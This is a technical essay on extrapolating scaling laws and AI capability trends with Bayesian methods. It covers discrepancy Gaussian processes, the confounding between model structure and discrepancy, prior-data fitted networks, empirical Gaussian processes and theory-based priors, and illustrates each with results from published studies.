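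If the structure has a 207-day doubling time, or 1.76 doublings a year, a drifting slope with τ = 0.7 implies a 10% probability that the trend will be falling after four years. The horizon of the best system released so far cannot decrease, so a falling trend makes little sense. This probability would be lower if the drifting slope tended to return to the structure's slope, and the standard deviation would then eventually grow only as √d. For loss, the drift should apply to the logarithm of the excess over the floor, log(L − E), so that no draw can fall below the floor.

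Another option is to let the correction's amplitude grow with x. *The KOH and BOH frameworks*, a tutorial on discrepancy models in physics, multiplies a squared-exponential kernel by (x·x′)^r. With r above zero, the standard deviation grows as x^r, which is appropriate when a theory is more reliable at small x. The correlations still fade with distance, so the central forecast returns to the scaling curve while its interval widens. This suits a forecaster whose best guess is the curve but who doesn't trust it to describe the distant future. A drifting slope is more suitable if changes in the trend tend to last.

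Forecasters can also learn the kernel from past curves, or train a network on simulated ones. They then have to judge which past curves are comparable instead of how smooth the curve should be. The data provide little information about s or τ beyond the range they cover, so choosing those values is a separate problem.

### Confounding between the structure and the discrepancy

The model comes from *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models* (Kennedy and O'Hagan, 2001), which covers predicting real systems, including a radiation release at Tomsk, with simulators whose inputs are partly unknown. The usual practice was to adjust the unknown inputs until the simulator matched the observations, then predict as if the adjusted values were exact. Kennedy and O'Hagan kept the uncertainty about the inputs and added δ to correct for errors in the simulator that remained even at the best-fitting values.

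In their model, θ and δ are *confounded*, a weakness that matters for forecasting. For any θ, setting δ to the difference between reality and m(x; θ) makes the sum match reality exactly. With unlimited data we would know the true curve within the measured range, but we still couldn't tell how much of it belongs to the structure and how much to the discrepancy.

In the time-horizon example, suppose the level of the line is uncertain too. One forecaster gives the level and the discrepancy a variance of 0.49 each. Another gives 0.09 to the level and 0.89 to the discrepancy. The total is 0.98 in both cases, so the last observation has the same likelihood under both priors, and both forecasters raise their estimate for that date by 0.92 doublings. The first attributes half of the increase to the level, which is permanent, so their long-range forecast stays 0.46 doublings above the original line.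 The second forecaster's long-range forecast stays only 0.08 doublings above it. Observations at other dates help separate the two parts because only the discrepancy varies over time, but they help little if the length-scale is longer than the series.

The same problem affects the high-floor and low-floor power laws of the first section, where about thirteen runs at C = 10 could bring the odds in favor of the true curve to 20 to 1. If we add a discrepancy with a standard deviation of 0.03 that varies independently between C = 1, 10 and 100, the odds cannot exceed about 2 to 1, even with unlimited runs at all three scales. This is because the curves differ by 0.035 at C = 10, and a discrepancy of that size is unsurprising. The forecaster avoids false confidence, but the prior on the floor again determines the forecast at C = 10^6.

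### What happens without a discrepancy

Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan (2014), in *Learning about Physical Parameters*, studied the confounding using the example of a machine that turns effort x into work y. In theory y = βx, and the true efficiency β is 0.65. Friction makes the real output 0.65x/(1 + 0.05x), which falls further below the line as effort increases. O'Hagan (2015), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, gives the estimates of β from a straight-line fit with no discrepancy term. Standard errors are in brackets.

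| Observations | Effort from 0.1 to 2 | Effort from 0.1 to 4 | Effort from 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.549 (0.063) | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.533 (0.023) |
| 31 | 0.656 (0.038) | 0.570 (0.017) | 0.529 (0.011) |
| 91 | 0.611 (0.021) | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.528 (0.007) |
| Unlimited | 0.605 (0) | 0.565 (0) | 0.529 (0) |

More data shrink the standard error around a wrong estimate. With effort between 2 and 6, the estimate from 11 observations is 5 standard errors below the truth, and the estimate from 91 is 17 standard errors below. The estimate also depends on the range of effort, because the best straight line through a curve depends on which part of the curve it is fitted to. O'Hagan points out that curvature in this example is hard to see without a lot of data, so a forecaster might not notice the problem.

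His other example is closer to a capability forecast, because it involves a turning point that the early data do not reach. An object in a hot medium warms up and then cools as the medium cools. The simulator gives the temperature as θ₁·t·exp(−θ₂·t), and the true curve is 10t·(1 + t²/10)^(−1.5), which peaks at 12.2 when t = 2.24. From 91 observations between t = 0.1 and t = 1, the fit without a discrepancy predicts a peak of 19.4 at t = 5.0. The stated standard error for the height is 1.55, so the true peak is almost 5 standard errors away. Observations from t = 0.4 to t = 4, which include the peak, bring the predicted height down to 11.9, but they also move the estimate of the initial heating rate θ₁ from 10.6 to 12.8, further from the true rate of 10.

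### Why a vague discrepancy does not rescue extrapolation

Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan then modelled δ for the simple machine as a zero-mean Gaussian process. Predictions within the range of the data became accurate and improved with more observations. The posterior for β became much wider and no longer narrowed around a wrong value as data accumulated. However, O'Hagan reports that it still missed the true value of 0.65.

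With data on efforts up to 4, the forecast at x = 6, outside the observed range, was acceptable, but extra observations did not improve it, and forecasts at larger x were worse. Far from the data, the Gaussian process contains no information about the discrepancy, so the forecast is just the simulator's output with its estimated parameter. O'Hagan notes that the intervals there are wide but may still be too narrow. *Inverse Uncertainty Quantification using the Modular Bayesian Approach based on Gaussian Process* (2018) calls extrapolation with a Gaussian process "inherently dangerous" and recommends designing the analysis to avoid it.

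Learning the true β improves the forecast only if the forecaster also knows how the friction grows beyond the data. At x = 6 the machine does 3.0 units of work. The line with the biased value, β = 0.565, predicts 3.4, and the line with the true β predicts 3.9. At x = 20 the machine does 6.5 units, and the two lines predict 11.3 and 13.0. The biased value is more accurate at both points because it already includes some of the friction's effect.

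Few constants in a scaling law have a true value in the sense that β does. The floor of a loss curve may have one, and an exponent derived from theory might too, but a doubling time only summarises a trend. Adding a discrepancy δ changes what the estimate means, even for the floor. *General Bayesian L2 calibration of mathematical models* (2021) reports that the values estimated by Kennedy and O'Hagan's method depend on the kernel chosen for δ. A forecaster who adds a flexible discrepancy to a power law should therefore not report the fitted floor as the irreducible loss.

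### Constraints and their cost

More informative priors for δ can separate it from the structure. For the simple machine, Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan used what an engineer would know about friction, namely that there is no loss at zero effort and that the loss grows with effort. They required δ and its slope to be zero at x = 0, and its slope to be negative at x = 0.5 and x = 1.5. They recovered the true parameter only with realistic priors of this kind. *Bayesian Model Calibration for Extrapolative Prediction via Gibbs Posteriors* (2019) states the lesson of their work more bluntly, saying that the only way to reduce the bias is to know the form of the discrepancy beforehand.

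*Physical Parameter Calibration* (2022) argues that such conditions on the slope are hard to obtain, and proposes fixing the average discrepancy over a chosen range instead, at zero by default. For the simple machine, with unlimited data, a zero average between x = 0.2 and x = 4 gives an estimate of 0.574. Restricting the condition to efforts between 0.2 and 1, where friction matters less, gives 0.628. The estimate is exactly 0.65 if the forecaster supplies the true average over the full range, about −0.16. The method therefore needs less detailed knowledge than a condition on slopes, but its accuracy still depends on how well the forecaster knows the theory's average error.

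Li and Xiong (2026), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation*, extend this approach by adding another flexible term and using a Bayesian fit. They report accurate predictions of how mirrors for chip-making machines behave at temperatures far above those in the data, so good constraints can make extrapolation work. For each unknown parameter, their method requires an independent estimate of the model's average error over some range. The two-variable scaling law would need five such estimates, and nobody has one for any range.

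Some methods avoid the need for outside knowledge by redefining the parameter. In *L₂ calibration*, the target is the θ that minimizes the average squared distance between the structure and the true curve over a chosen range. The orthogonal Gaussian process, which Li and Xiong credit to Plumlee, has a related effect. It excludes from δ any shape that a small change in θ could produce. If the structure is a straight line, for instance, δ must have zero average and no overall slope within the chosen range. Data can then determine θ, but the value depends on the range. For the simple machine, the L₂ target (bottom row of the table above) moves from 0.605 to 0.529 as the range shifts. Li and Xiong accordingly warn that such a well-defined target does not guarantee reliable extrapolation.

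A limit on the size of δ has a similar purpose. *Discrepancy Modeling with Intermediate Variables* (2026) applies a *scaled* Gaussian process, which constrains the overall size of the discrepancy, to a nuclear physics problem. The structure then has to explain as much of the data as it can. But if the structure is badly wrong, a tight limit makes the fit biased and overconfident, as it would be with no discrepancy term.

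Sign constraints can change a forecast substantially without any new data. Suppose a forecaster believes AI progress can only exceed the historical trend and therefore requires δ to be positive four years ahead. Under the squared-exponential kernel from the earlier example, this raises the expected horizon by 0.56 doublings and cuts the standard deviation from 0.70 to 0.42. With the drifting slope, and counting only drift after the last observation, the expected value rises by 2.6 doublings, a factor of six. An engineer can justify a sign constraint on friction from physics, but the equivalent belief about time horizons is almost the forecast itself, so the forecaster should report it as an assumption.

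### Tests on training curves

Researchers have tested similar models on learning curves, which record performance during a single training run. The models forecast the later part of the same run, so the tests give only indirect evidence about forecasts for larger AI models or future systems. But learning curves are plentiful, and forecasts of them can soon be checked.

In *Scaling Laws for Hyperparameter Optimization*, Kadra, Wistuba and colleagues (2023) wanted to find good training settings without finishing every run. They compared a power law with a floor, a plain Gaussian process and a neural network on LCBench, a collection of training runs with 2,000 combinations of settings and 35 datasets. They used each model to predict the end of a curve from its beginning, and measured how well the predicted ranking of the runs matched the true ranking. The power law, with three constants, did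 better than the neural network, with 288 parameters. Kadra and colleagues concluded from the whole comparison that assuming a power law improves the forecasts.

Their own method, Deep Power Laws, uses a neural network to predict the three constants from the training settings, so that runs with similar settings inform one another. It ranked the runs even better. Some curves clearly did not follow a power law, but using broken or shifted power laws instead did not improve the results. A method that overestimated every run by the same amount would still get a perfect ranking score. Kadra and colleagues also examined absolute errors and judged the predictions of final performance accurate. They were less satisfied with the uncertainty estimates, which came from disagreement among five separately trained networks and were worse than those of standard Gaussian processes. They planned to combine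 power laws with Gaussian processes next.

*Task Specialization Fine-Tuning for Contextual Reinforcement Learning* (August 2026) tests a scaling curve with a Gaussian-process correction. To decide how to divide a training budget among several copies of a model that specialise in different tasks, the researchers need to predict how performance on each task will change with more training. Their standard curve is an exponential approach to a limit, L ± B·e^(−cu), where u is the budget spent so far. They compared it with a plain Gaussian process and with a hybrid, in which they fitted the exponential first, fitted a Gaussian process to the residuals, and added the two predictions.

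The researchers compared the methods on a delivery-routing problem, forecasting 50 budget units ahead. Each unit was 100 training epochs of 10,000 data samples each. They measured *recall*, which is the share of tasks identified by the forecast among those the model would perform well enough. The exponential had consistently higher recall than the plain Gaussian process, whose long-range predictions were unstable and very uncertain. The hybrid improved on the plain Gaussian process and often came close to the exponential, but the researchers kept the exponential because the hybrid had no clear advantage over it and took much longer to compute.

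A correction that fades with distance from the data would produce this result, because the hybrid's forecast would return to the exponential. The order of fitting also favours this result. Fitting the exponential first resolves the confounding by attributing to it everything it can explain. The Gaussian process then fits only the residuals, which in these runs were mostly short-lived fluctuations.

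The paper also compares seven parametric curves on the routing problem and on a simulated walking robot. The table gives each curve's mean squared error on the part of training used for fitting and on later training.

| Curve | Routing, fitted | Routing, later | Robot, fitted | Robot, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0.028 | 0.104 | 0.0007 | 0.0013 |
| Power law | 0.065 | 0.192 | 0.0007 | 0.0010 |
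| Logarithmic | 0.063 | 0.180 | 0.0008 | 0.0011 |
| Quadratic | 0.027 | 0.565 | 0.0006 | 0.0126 |
| Cubic | 0.016 | 0.585 | 0.0006 | 1.970 |
| Quartic | 0.015 | 11.139 | 0.0005 | 11.286 |
| Two straight pieces | 0.015 | 0.147 | 0.0005 | 0.0101 |

The quartic has the lowest fitted error on both problems but by far the highest error on later training. The first three curves can only rise or only fall, and on the whole they extrapolate best, even though the real curves rarely move in only one direction. When the researchers sampled ten points from each run, fewer than 2% of the routing curves and none of the robot curves did. So a structure can be false in detail and still improve a forecast. On the routing problem, however, a more flexible curve made of two straight pieces predicted later training better than the power law did.

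Lower forecast error also did not always lead to better decisions. On the robot problem, the cubic's later error was about 1,500 times the exponential's, yet dividing the budget according to the cubic gave adequate performance on 89.7% of tasks, compared with 88.4% for the exponential. The routing results come from a single random seed, so small differences may be due to chance. The test of the hybrid also used only the central prediction and measured recall, which does not show how well the predictive distribution represents uncertainty. The main reason to add a discrepancy to a long-range scaling forecast is to represent that uncertainty more accurately.

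## Priors built from simulated and past curves

A forecaster can also specify a prior with a set of complete example curves, taken from a simulator or from earlier training runs, instead of a formula. The forecaster then treats a new curve as another of the same kind. If half of the examples with a similar beginning later level off, the forecaster gives the new curve a probability of about one half of levelling off.

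### Training a network on simulated curves

A *prior-data fitted network* (PFN), a method that Müller and colleagues introduced in 2021, learns to forecast from simulated curves. Its training repeats four steps:

1. The simulator draws a curve from the prior and adds noise.
2. It cuts the curve into early points, which the network sees, and later points, which it does not see.
3. The network outputs a probability distribution for each later point.
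4. The training algorithm adjusts the network to raise the log score of those distributions.

After training, the forecaster gives the network real measurements in place of the simulated early points. The network then outputs predictive distributions without further fitting.

The network never calculates a posterior, but training pushes its output towards the Bayesian predictive distribution. Consider all the simulated cases with the same early points. Their later points vary, and the frequency of each value matches the probability from Bayes' rule, because the curves came from the prior and the noise from the likelihood. The average log score is highest when the stated probabilities equal these frequencies. If p is the exact predictive distribution and q is the network's output, then

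average log score of q = average log score of p − average KL(p ‖ q)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the mismatch between two distributions. It is zero if they are the same and positive otherwise. Only the last term depends on the network, so raising the log score reduces the mismatch.

For example, suppose a simulator draws the high-floor and low-floor curves from the first section equally often, with a noise of 0.05. Of the simulated runs with a loss of 2.501 at C = 10, 56% come from the high-floor curve, which is the posterior probability calculated earlier. A network that splits its forecast at C = 10^6 between the curves in any other proportion gets a lower average score.

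The result holds only on average over the simulated curves, and only if the network is large enough and trains for long enough. It gives no guarantee for a real curve that resembles nothing in the simulator. But the prior can be anything that a programmer can simulate, because a PFN needs only example curves drawn from it. The sampler that Chen and colleagues used has to evaluate the prior probability of each set of constants, which is awkward if, say, the number of breaks is random.

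### The simulated curves of NSL-PFN

*Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* applies the method to scaling data with a network called NSL-PFN. Its simulator builds each curve from segments. A falling segment follows either the plateau form of Alabdulmohsin and colleagues or a power law with an offset, y = a·(1/x + d)^b, which levels off at a·d^b. A rising segment follows an S-shaped curve. The simulator draws the constants of each segment at random, rescales the segment to a random height, joins it to the end of the previous one and adds noise. It produces three kinds of curve:

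- a single falling segment
- two to four falling segments, with breaks at random positions
- a fall, a rise and a second fall.

The last kind imitates *double descent*, a pattern in which a model's error falls, rises and then falls again as the model or its dataset grows. The researchers trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 1.6 million simulated curves, which took about 2.6 hours on one graphics processor. The network divides the range of possible results into 1,000 bins and assigns each a probability, so a forecast can have several peaks or a long tail.

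They then tested it on real curves from four collections: 72 from image classification, 44 from language tasks, 192 from training large language models, and 16 that show double descent. In the table, the first number is the average error in the logarithm of the result, so 0.03 means roughly 3%. For methods that give predictive distributions, the number in brackets is the average log score.

| Method | Image | Language | Large language models | Double descent |
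|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law with a floor | 0.0823 | 0.0367 | 0.0545 | 0.1140 |
| Plateau form | 0.0415 | 0.0249 | 0.0410 | 0.0910 |
| Broken law | 0.0406 | 0.0223 | 0.0998 | 0.0468 |
| Plateau form, Bayesian fit | 0.0422 (3.02) | 0.0235 (2.22) | 0.0417 (1.79) | 0.0925 (−0.26) |
| Broken law, Bayesian fit | 0.0645 (2.92) | 0.0582 (2.53) | 0.0690 (2.73) | 0.0494 (1.25) |
| LC-PFN | 0.0428 (2.43) | 0.0398 (1.52) | 0.0289 (2.80) | 0.0706 (1.32) |
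| NSL-PFN | 0.0280 (3.33) | 0.0194 (2.77) | 0.0271 (2.79) | 0.0335 (2.57) |

NSL-PFN has the lowest error in every column. It also has the highest log score, except on the large language models, where LC-PFN scores 0.01 higher. LC-PFN is an earlier network that Adriaensen and colleagues trained in 2023 on simulated learning curves. The large-language-model collection records performance against the number of tokens seen so far, which is close to the kind of data LC-PFN was meant for. LC-PFN did much worse on double descent, a shape its simulator never produced.

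Flexible fits with no structure did far worse. A Bayesian regression on splines had an error of 0.55 on the image curves and an average log score of −49. A Gaussian process whose kernel came from a neural network had an error of 0.20 and a log score of −1.9. Both methods learned only from the visible part of each curve, so neither favoured the shapes that scaling curves usually take.

NSL-PFN's lead over the broken law is less certain on language tasks. The researchers chose the broken law's number of breaks by checking which number best predicted the last 10% of the visible points. When they checked only the final visible point, the law's error on language tasks fell from 0.0223 to 0.0186, slightly below NSL-PFN's, although this average excludes some fits that failed. On double descent the error fell to 0.0379, still above NSL-PFN's. The scores of the Bayesian version of the broken law also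 partly reflect a vague prior, which put very wide distributions on the law's constants.

The researchers also adjusted the simulator by hand until its curves looked like real ones from several fields. The comparison favours NSL-PFN to the extent that those real curves included the test curves. An automatic search later found slightly better settings for the simulator, so the hand-tuned settings were not the best possible.

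### The price of a wider prior

The researchers also trained versions of the network on narrower sets of simulated curves. All three versions in the table use both formulas for the falling segments.

| Test curves | No breaks | Breaks | Breaks and upward stretches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 0.038 (2.90) | 0.032 (3.24) | 0.028 (3.33) |
| Language | 0.015 (2.92) | 0.015 (2.82) | 0.019 (2.77) |
| Large language models | 0.032 (2.23) | 0.027 (2.74) | 0.027 (2.79) |
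| Double descent | 0.071 (1.20) | 0.051 (2.12) | 0.033 (2.57) |

Allowing upward stretches cut the error on double descent from 0.051 to 0.033 but raised it on language tasks from 0.015 to 0.019. The language curves are mostly simple, so a network trained on curves with reversals sometimes forecasts one that does not occur. Allowing breaks left the error on the language curves at 0.015 but worsened the log score from 2.92 to 2.82, which is consistent with equally good central forecasts and intervals that were wider than necessary.

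Whether to use the wider prior depends on how often curves reverse. Including upward stretches in the prior raised the log score by 0.45 on double descent curves and lowered it by 0.05 on language tasks. If every future curve resembled one of these two collections, the wider prior would have the better average log score as long as at least a tenth of the curves showed double descent. For it to have the better average error, the share would have to be at least 18%. The forecaster has to estimate this share for a new field, because it can't be determined from a benchmark of past curves.

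### No new break after a fall

The simulator's prior also includes a rule for where to cut each curve. A curve with one falling segment can be cut anywhere, a curve with several falling segments only in the last one, and a fall-rise-fall curve only during the rise or the second fall. As a result, when the visible points in the network's training examples end in a fall, the same segment always continues without a new break, and when they end in a rise, a fall always follows later.

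The researchers justify the rule by arguing that training on breaks that have left no trace in the data would make the forecasts too uncertain to be accurate, since almost anything could happen after such a break. The half of the rule that concerns rising segments clearly helped. When the visible part of a double-descent curve ended in a rise, the broken law extended the rise indefinitely, but NSL-PFN forecast an eventual fall at an uncertain point. NSL-PFN failed to forecast the rise that followed when the visible part ended during the first fall.

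The network can still forecast one kind of sudden improvement. A curve in the plateau form can be cut off while it is still flat, so the network has learned that a steep fall may follow a flat beginning. It has not learned that steady improvement may speed up or stall, and such changes matter in capability forecasts. The time-horizon trend may already have sped up, since its doubling time is much shorter when measured from 2024.

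For this reason, NSL-PFN's intervals after a fall are conditional on no further breaks, much as an ordinary confidence band is conditional on the formula. A forecaster can add the missing uncertainty afterwards. Suppose the network's forecast has a standard deviation of 0.02, and the forecaster moves 10% of the probability to a distribution with the same centre and a standard deviation of 0.2. If no break occurs, this lowers the log score by at most about 0.1. If a break moves the result by 0.1, the log score is −1.7 instead of −9.5. The change improves the average score if breaks of this size occur in more than about one case in 80.

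### Estimating the prior from past curves

A simulator that researchers tune by eye depends on past curves indirectly. Lin, Ament and colleagues at Meta use them directly. In *Empirical Gaussian Processes* (Lin, Ament and colleagues, 2026), they take S past curves f₁, …, f_S and use their average as the mean function and their sample covariance as the kernel:

m(x) = (1/S)·Σ fᵢ(x)

k(x, x′) = (1/S)·Σ (fᵢ(x) − m(x))·(fᵢ(x′) − m(x′))

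The forecaster then applies the usual Gaussian-process formulas to the new curve. The forecaster doesn't have to choose a length-scale, because the past curves show how strongly an early value predicts a later one. Lin and colleagues prove that as the number of past curves grows, the result approaches the Gaussian process closest in KL divergence to the process that generated them.

Suppose five past runs had losses of 3.0, 3.1, 3.2, 3.3 and 3.4 early in training, and final losses of 2.50, 2.62, 2.60, 2.70 and 2.78 in the same order. On average, a run with an early loss 0.10 above the early mean had a final loss 0.064 above the final mean. If measurement noise is negligible, the method forecasts a final loss of 2.54 for a new run with an early loss of 3.05, with a standard deviation of 0.03. With a single early measurement, the central forecast matches that of a linear regression of final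 loss on early loss.

The example also shows that the forecast is no less certain when a new run is unlike the past ones. A run with an early loss of 4.0 is unlike any of the five, but its forecast of 3.15 has the same standard deviation of 0.03. Even with more measurements, every central forecast is the average past curve plus a weighted sum of the past curves' departures from it, so it cannot have a break at a scale where no past curve has one. Lin and colleagues address a related problem by making the prior return to an ordinary kernel at values of x that the past data do not cover. This widens the interval for a longer run but does not help with a run of the usual length that behaves in a new way.

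Past curves are often incomplete, because engineers stop unpromising runs early. Lin and colleagues estimate the missing part of each curve, and the uncertainty in that estimate, from the current mean and covariance. They then recalculate the mean and covariance from the completed curves and repeat both steps. They tested the method on LCBench, the collection of training runs that Kadra and colleagues used. They forecast 1,000 curves per dataset and cut short 40% of the past curves to imitate early stopping. The Empirical Gaussian Process gave more accurate forecasts and better predictive distributions than power laws or LC-PFN, especially near the start of a run. Its average rank improved roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of past curves. But those past curves came from the same dataset as the test curves, and LC-PFN had no past curves from that dataset.

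### Predicting a curve with no measurements

The Empirical Gaussian Process treats every past curve as equally relevant, whereas *Zero-Shot Performance Prediction for Probabilistic Scaling Laws* (Schram, Hiller and colleagues, 2025) groups related curves. It uses a *hierarchical* Gaussian process, developed by Ma and colleagues, that draws a common curve from one Gaussian process and then draws each individual curve from a second one centred on the common curve. Each group also has hidden coordinates, and groups with similar coordinates have similar curves. The method can therefore predict the whole curve of a model that nobody has trained, which is called zero-shot prediction.

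Schram and colleagues applied it to about 30 small language models, grouped by layer width, with the number of layers varying within each group. They kept only 11 points from each curve. With the five largest models held out, the average error of the predicted losses was 0.12, compared with 0.18 for a simpler hierarchical model and 2.70 for a Bayesian neural network. Earlier researchers had tested that kind of network with at least 256 curves. The comparison shows that grouping the curves explicitly can make up for having few of them.

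They then fitted a pure power law to the lowest losses at each level of compute, using the real curves for some models and the predicted curves for the rest. The table compares the results with the law fitted to a full set of real curves. The ranges show the variation over ten repetitions.

| Share of full training compute spent | Fitted exponent |
|---|---|
| 21% | 0.043 ± 0.002 |
| 34% | 0.052 ± 0.005 |
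| 85% | 0.059 ± 0.006 |
| 100% | 0.056 |

The version that uses the least compute varies least between repetitions but has the largest error. Its repetitions gave similar exponents, which differ from the real one by more than six times their spread. At 10^19 operations, in the middle of the fitted range, it predicts almost the same loss as the full law, about 2.9. At 10^23 operations, it predicts 2.0, while the full law predicts 1.7. A prior that pulls the largest models towards the average of the smaller ones would produce an error in this direction.

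The uncertainty was more useful for choosing which model to train next. When Schram and colleagues always chose the model with the most uncertain curve, the predicted scaling law was more consistent than when they chose at random. Training the largest model first gave similar accuracy, but it used more compute and its results varied more. NSL-PFN also gave better forecasts than the Bayesian baselines when each method's next measurement was taken at the scale where its forecast was most uncertain.

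### Meta's test on recommendation models

Engineers at Meta have also used the Empirical Gaussian Process. In *Predictable Scaling*, Wesanekar, Yang and colleagues (2026) wanted to predict how much a proposed change would improve or harm a recommendation model at full scale. They trained a reduced version of the model with and without the change, which saved 79% to 88% of the compute, and used the relative difference in loss as the forecast. They then tried to improve the forecast by extending the learning curves of the small runs. The prior came from only 13 past curves for a model with one specialised task and 9 for a much larger foundation model.

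The table gives the average absolute error for changes held out of the fitting. The unit is the noise floor, the standard deviation of the results when engineers train the same model repeatedly. The models predict clicks and conversions (such as purchases).

| Model and outcome | Held-out changes | Small run alone | With the Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised, clicks | 14 | 0.865 ± 0.776 | 0.738 ± 0.657 |
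| Foundation, clicks (first output) | 7 | 2.150 ± 1.692 | 0.701 ± 0.552 |
| Foundation, clicks (second output) | 7 | 1.750 ± 1.466 | 0.753 ± 0.631 |
| Foundation, conversions | 7 | 0.950 ± 0.556 | 0.854 ± 0.500 |

Wesanekar and colleagues label the ranges as standard errors, but they are probably standard deviations across the changes. The standard error of an average of absolute errors cannot exceed the average itself, yet one of their results on public data is 0.814 ± 1.575. If the ranges are standard deviations, the standard errors for the specialised model are about 0.2, larger than the improvement of 0.13, which the researchers call only indicative. The improvement on the foundation model's first click output is then about twice its combined standard error, and the improvement on conversions is about a third of its combined standard error. If the label is correct after all, none of the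 improvements is larger than its combined standard error. Since both methods forecast the same changes, the spread of the paired differences would give a better test.

The prior made no difference to some decisions. Six of the 14 changes to the specialised model had effects above the noise floor, and every method, including using the small run alone, ranked these six correctly.

In tests on four public recommendation models, the largest gain was on DLRM, where the Gaussian process reduced the error from 4.567 to 0.893 noise floors. A linear regression reduced it to 0.921, so a simple correction for a consistent bias accounts for nearly all of the gain. In one of the 24 combinations of model and reduction method, the error was 0.944 both before and after, although Wesanekar and colleagues claim an improvement in all 24. When they shrank only DLRM's embeddings, the tables of numbers that represent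 its input categories, the small runs ranked the changes no better than chance, and the Gaussian process did not improve the ranking.

This failure follows from the design. The Gaussian process predicts where a small run's learning curve will end, but extending that result to the full model requires a separate assumption that the difference between two versions carries over from small scale to full scale. Past learning curves of small runs contain no evidence about that assumption, so engineers can check it only against changes they have already tested at full scale.

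### Whether a network can do without a prior

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuNeu, a network designed to avoid such assumptions. The paper describes it as the first model to predict scores on individual tasks "without parametric or prior assumptions". NeuNeu takes as input a language model's accuracy on a task during the first 20% of a training run, the amount of compute between measurements, and the probabilities the language model gives to a long sample of text. It outputs five quantiles of the accuracy at a later point in the run.

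Hu and colleagues trained NeuNeu on 144 real runs, covering six model sizes and 24 datasets. Each run included 66 tasks, giving 9,504 accuracy curves. On new runs, NeuNeu's average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for logistic scaling laws, which convert a model's loss into accuracy through an S-shaped curve. Its 80% intervals contained 77.6% of the results, so they were only slightly too narrow overall, but coverage could be worse on unfamiliar models.

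The two methods had different information. The logistic laws used the true loss at the later point, which a forecaster would not know. But they did not use the new run's own accuracies, so they could not adjust for a model that was unusually good at a task for its loss. The 44% therefore reflects the benefits of both a more flexible curve and data from the run itself.

LC-PFN is a fairer comparison because it was given the same first 20% of each run. It did only about as well as the logistic laws. A version of NeuNeu that was also given only accuracies and compute achieved about 90% of the full NeuNeu's improvement over the logistic laws. On HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, LC-PFN had an average error of 1.75 points and this version 0.92. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the errors were 3.81 and 2.11. The two networks differ in design, but the most obvious difference is that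 LC-PFN was trained on many kinds of simulated learning curves and NeuNeu on the accuracy curves of real language models. Hu and colleagues also attribute the gap to this difference in training data.

NeuNeu's training curves act as a prior. Its training rewards quantile forecasts much as a PFN's training rewards probabilities. The average penalty is lowest when each forecast quantile equals the true quantile among training cases with the same beginning. Given enough runs, NeuNeu's forecasts would approach the quantiles of a Bayesian predictive distribution whose prior is the population of runs it trained on. With only 144 runs, that population has gaps, and the network's design determines how it fills them. As Hu and colleagues note, nobody had to write down a formula, because the choice of training runs determines the prior instead.

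That prior transferred well to new models and tasks. NeuNeu was trained on models with at most one billion parameters, but it was also more accurate than the other methods on Pythia models with up to 12 billion and on a model that was not a pure transformer. The logistic and broken laws had errors about four times as large on these models as on new runs of familiar ones. When Hu and colleagues withheld 13 tasks from the training data, NeuNeu still predicted performance on them better than logistic laws fitted to those tasks. In every test, however, NeuNeu was given measurements from the first fifth of the run it was forecasting, which a developer deciding whether to start a larger run does not have.

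### From training curves to capability histories

Past training curves are plentiful because researchers can always start another run, and LCBench alone has 70,000. But there is only one history of frontier capability, meaning the performance of the best AI systems at each date. If a forecaster applied the Empirical Gaussian Process to that one history, the mean function would be the history itself and the covariance would be zero everywhere, so the prior would predict an exact repetition with no uncertainty.

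Forecasters can sometimes build a prior from a single series by cutting it into overlapping windows and treating each one as a past curve. Lin and colleagues did this with the record of atmospheric carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa in Hawaii, and their forecast had an error about 21% lower than that of a kernel an expert had designed for the same data. The method works if the process keeps repeating the same patterns and the series is much longer than the forecast. The time-horizon series covers only about seven years. A window with two years of data and a four-year forecast would span six of them, so all such windows would contain mostly the same observations.

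Treating each benchmark as a separate history adds curves, but few of them are independent, because the same growth in compute and investment drives them all. The histories of other technologies are more independent, but the forecaster has to decide which technologies AI resembles, and that choice may largely determine the forecast. A PFN needs no past histories, but its simulator still needs a rule for how often capability trends accelerate or stall, and we have no collection of completed trends to check that rule against.

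Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their method estimates a prior poorly when data are scarce, and that such cases call for stronger parametric assumptions. Data on frontier capability are extremely scarce, so forecasters still have to rely on a formula or a theory and decide how far to trust it.

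## Setting the prior's strength when the structure may be wrong

Every structured prior needs a setting for how closely the curve must follow the structure. In a Gaussian-process correction, that setting is the amplitude of the discrepancy, which is hard to judge by intuition. Macroeconomists have a more intuitive setting. Their theories often forecast poorly, and their flexible models have too many coefficients for the available data, so they have long tried to combine the two.

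### A theory as artificial data

Del Negro and Schorfheide (2003), in *Priors from General Equilibrium Models for VARs*, used a *vector autoregression* (VAR), a flexible model that predicts several economic series from the recent values of all of them. Theirs predicted output growth, inflation and the interest rate from the previous four quarters, and had 39 coefficients. Their structure was a theory of how households, firms and a central bank interact, with 13 parameters. They fitted the VAR to the real data and the theory together. The prior's strength was λ, the number of artificial observations the theory was worth for each real one. With λ = 0.5 and 80 real observations, the theory counts as much as 40 observations would.

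The case of a single slope shows what this does to an estimate. Let b₁ be the slope that best fits the real data and b₀ the slope the theory implies. Let S be the sum of squares of x in the real data, measured from its mean, and S* the same sum in the artificial data. The slope that minimises the squared errors over both sets is

b = (S*·b₀ + S·b₁) / (S* + S)

If the artificial observations are spread over x in the same way as the real ones, S* = λS, and the formula becomes

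b = (λ·b₀ + b₁) / (λ + 1)

The estimate is therefore a weighted average of the theory's slope and the data's slope. The VAR version has the same form, with matrices in place of S and S*. Del Negro and Schorfheide use the averages that the theory implies for the artificial observations instead of simulating the observations, so the prior does not change between runs of the program.

At λ = 0, the estimate is the ordinary least-squares fit. As λ grows, the VAR's coefficients approach values that the theory allows. The theory's own parameters are unknown, so the data still determine which of those values fit best. A forecaster can therefore hold firmly to a shape, such as exponential growth, and still learn the growth rate from the data. If the structure also fixes the growth rate, the data have almost no effect on the estimated rate when λ is very large.

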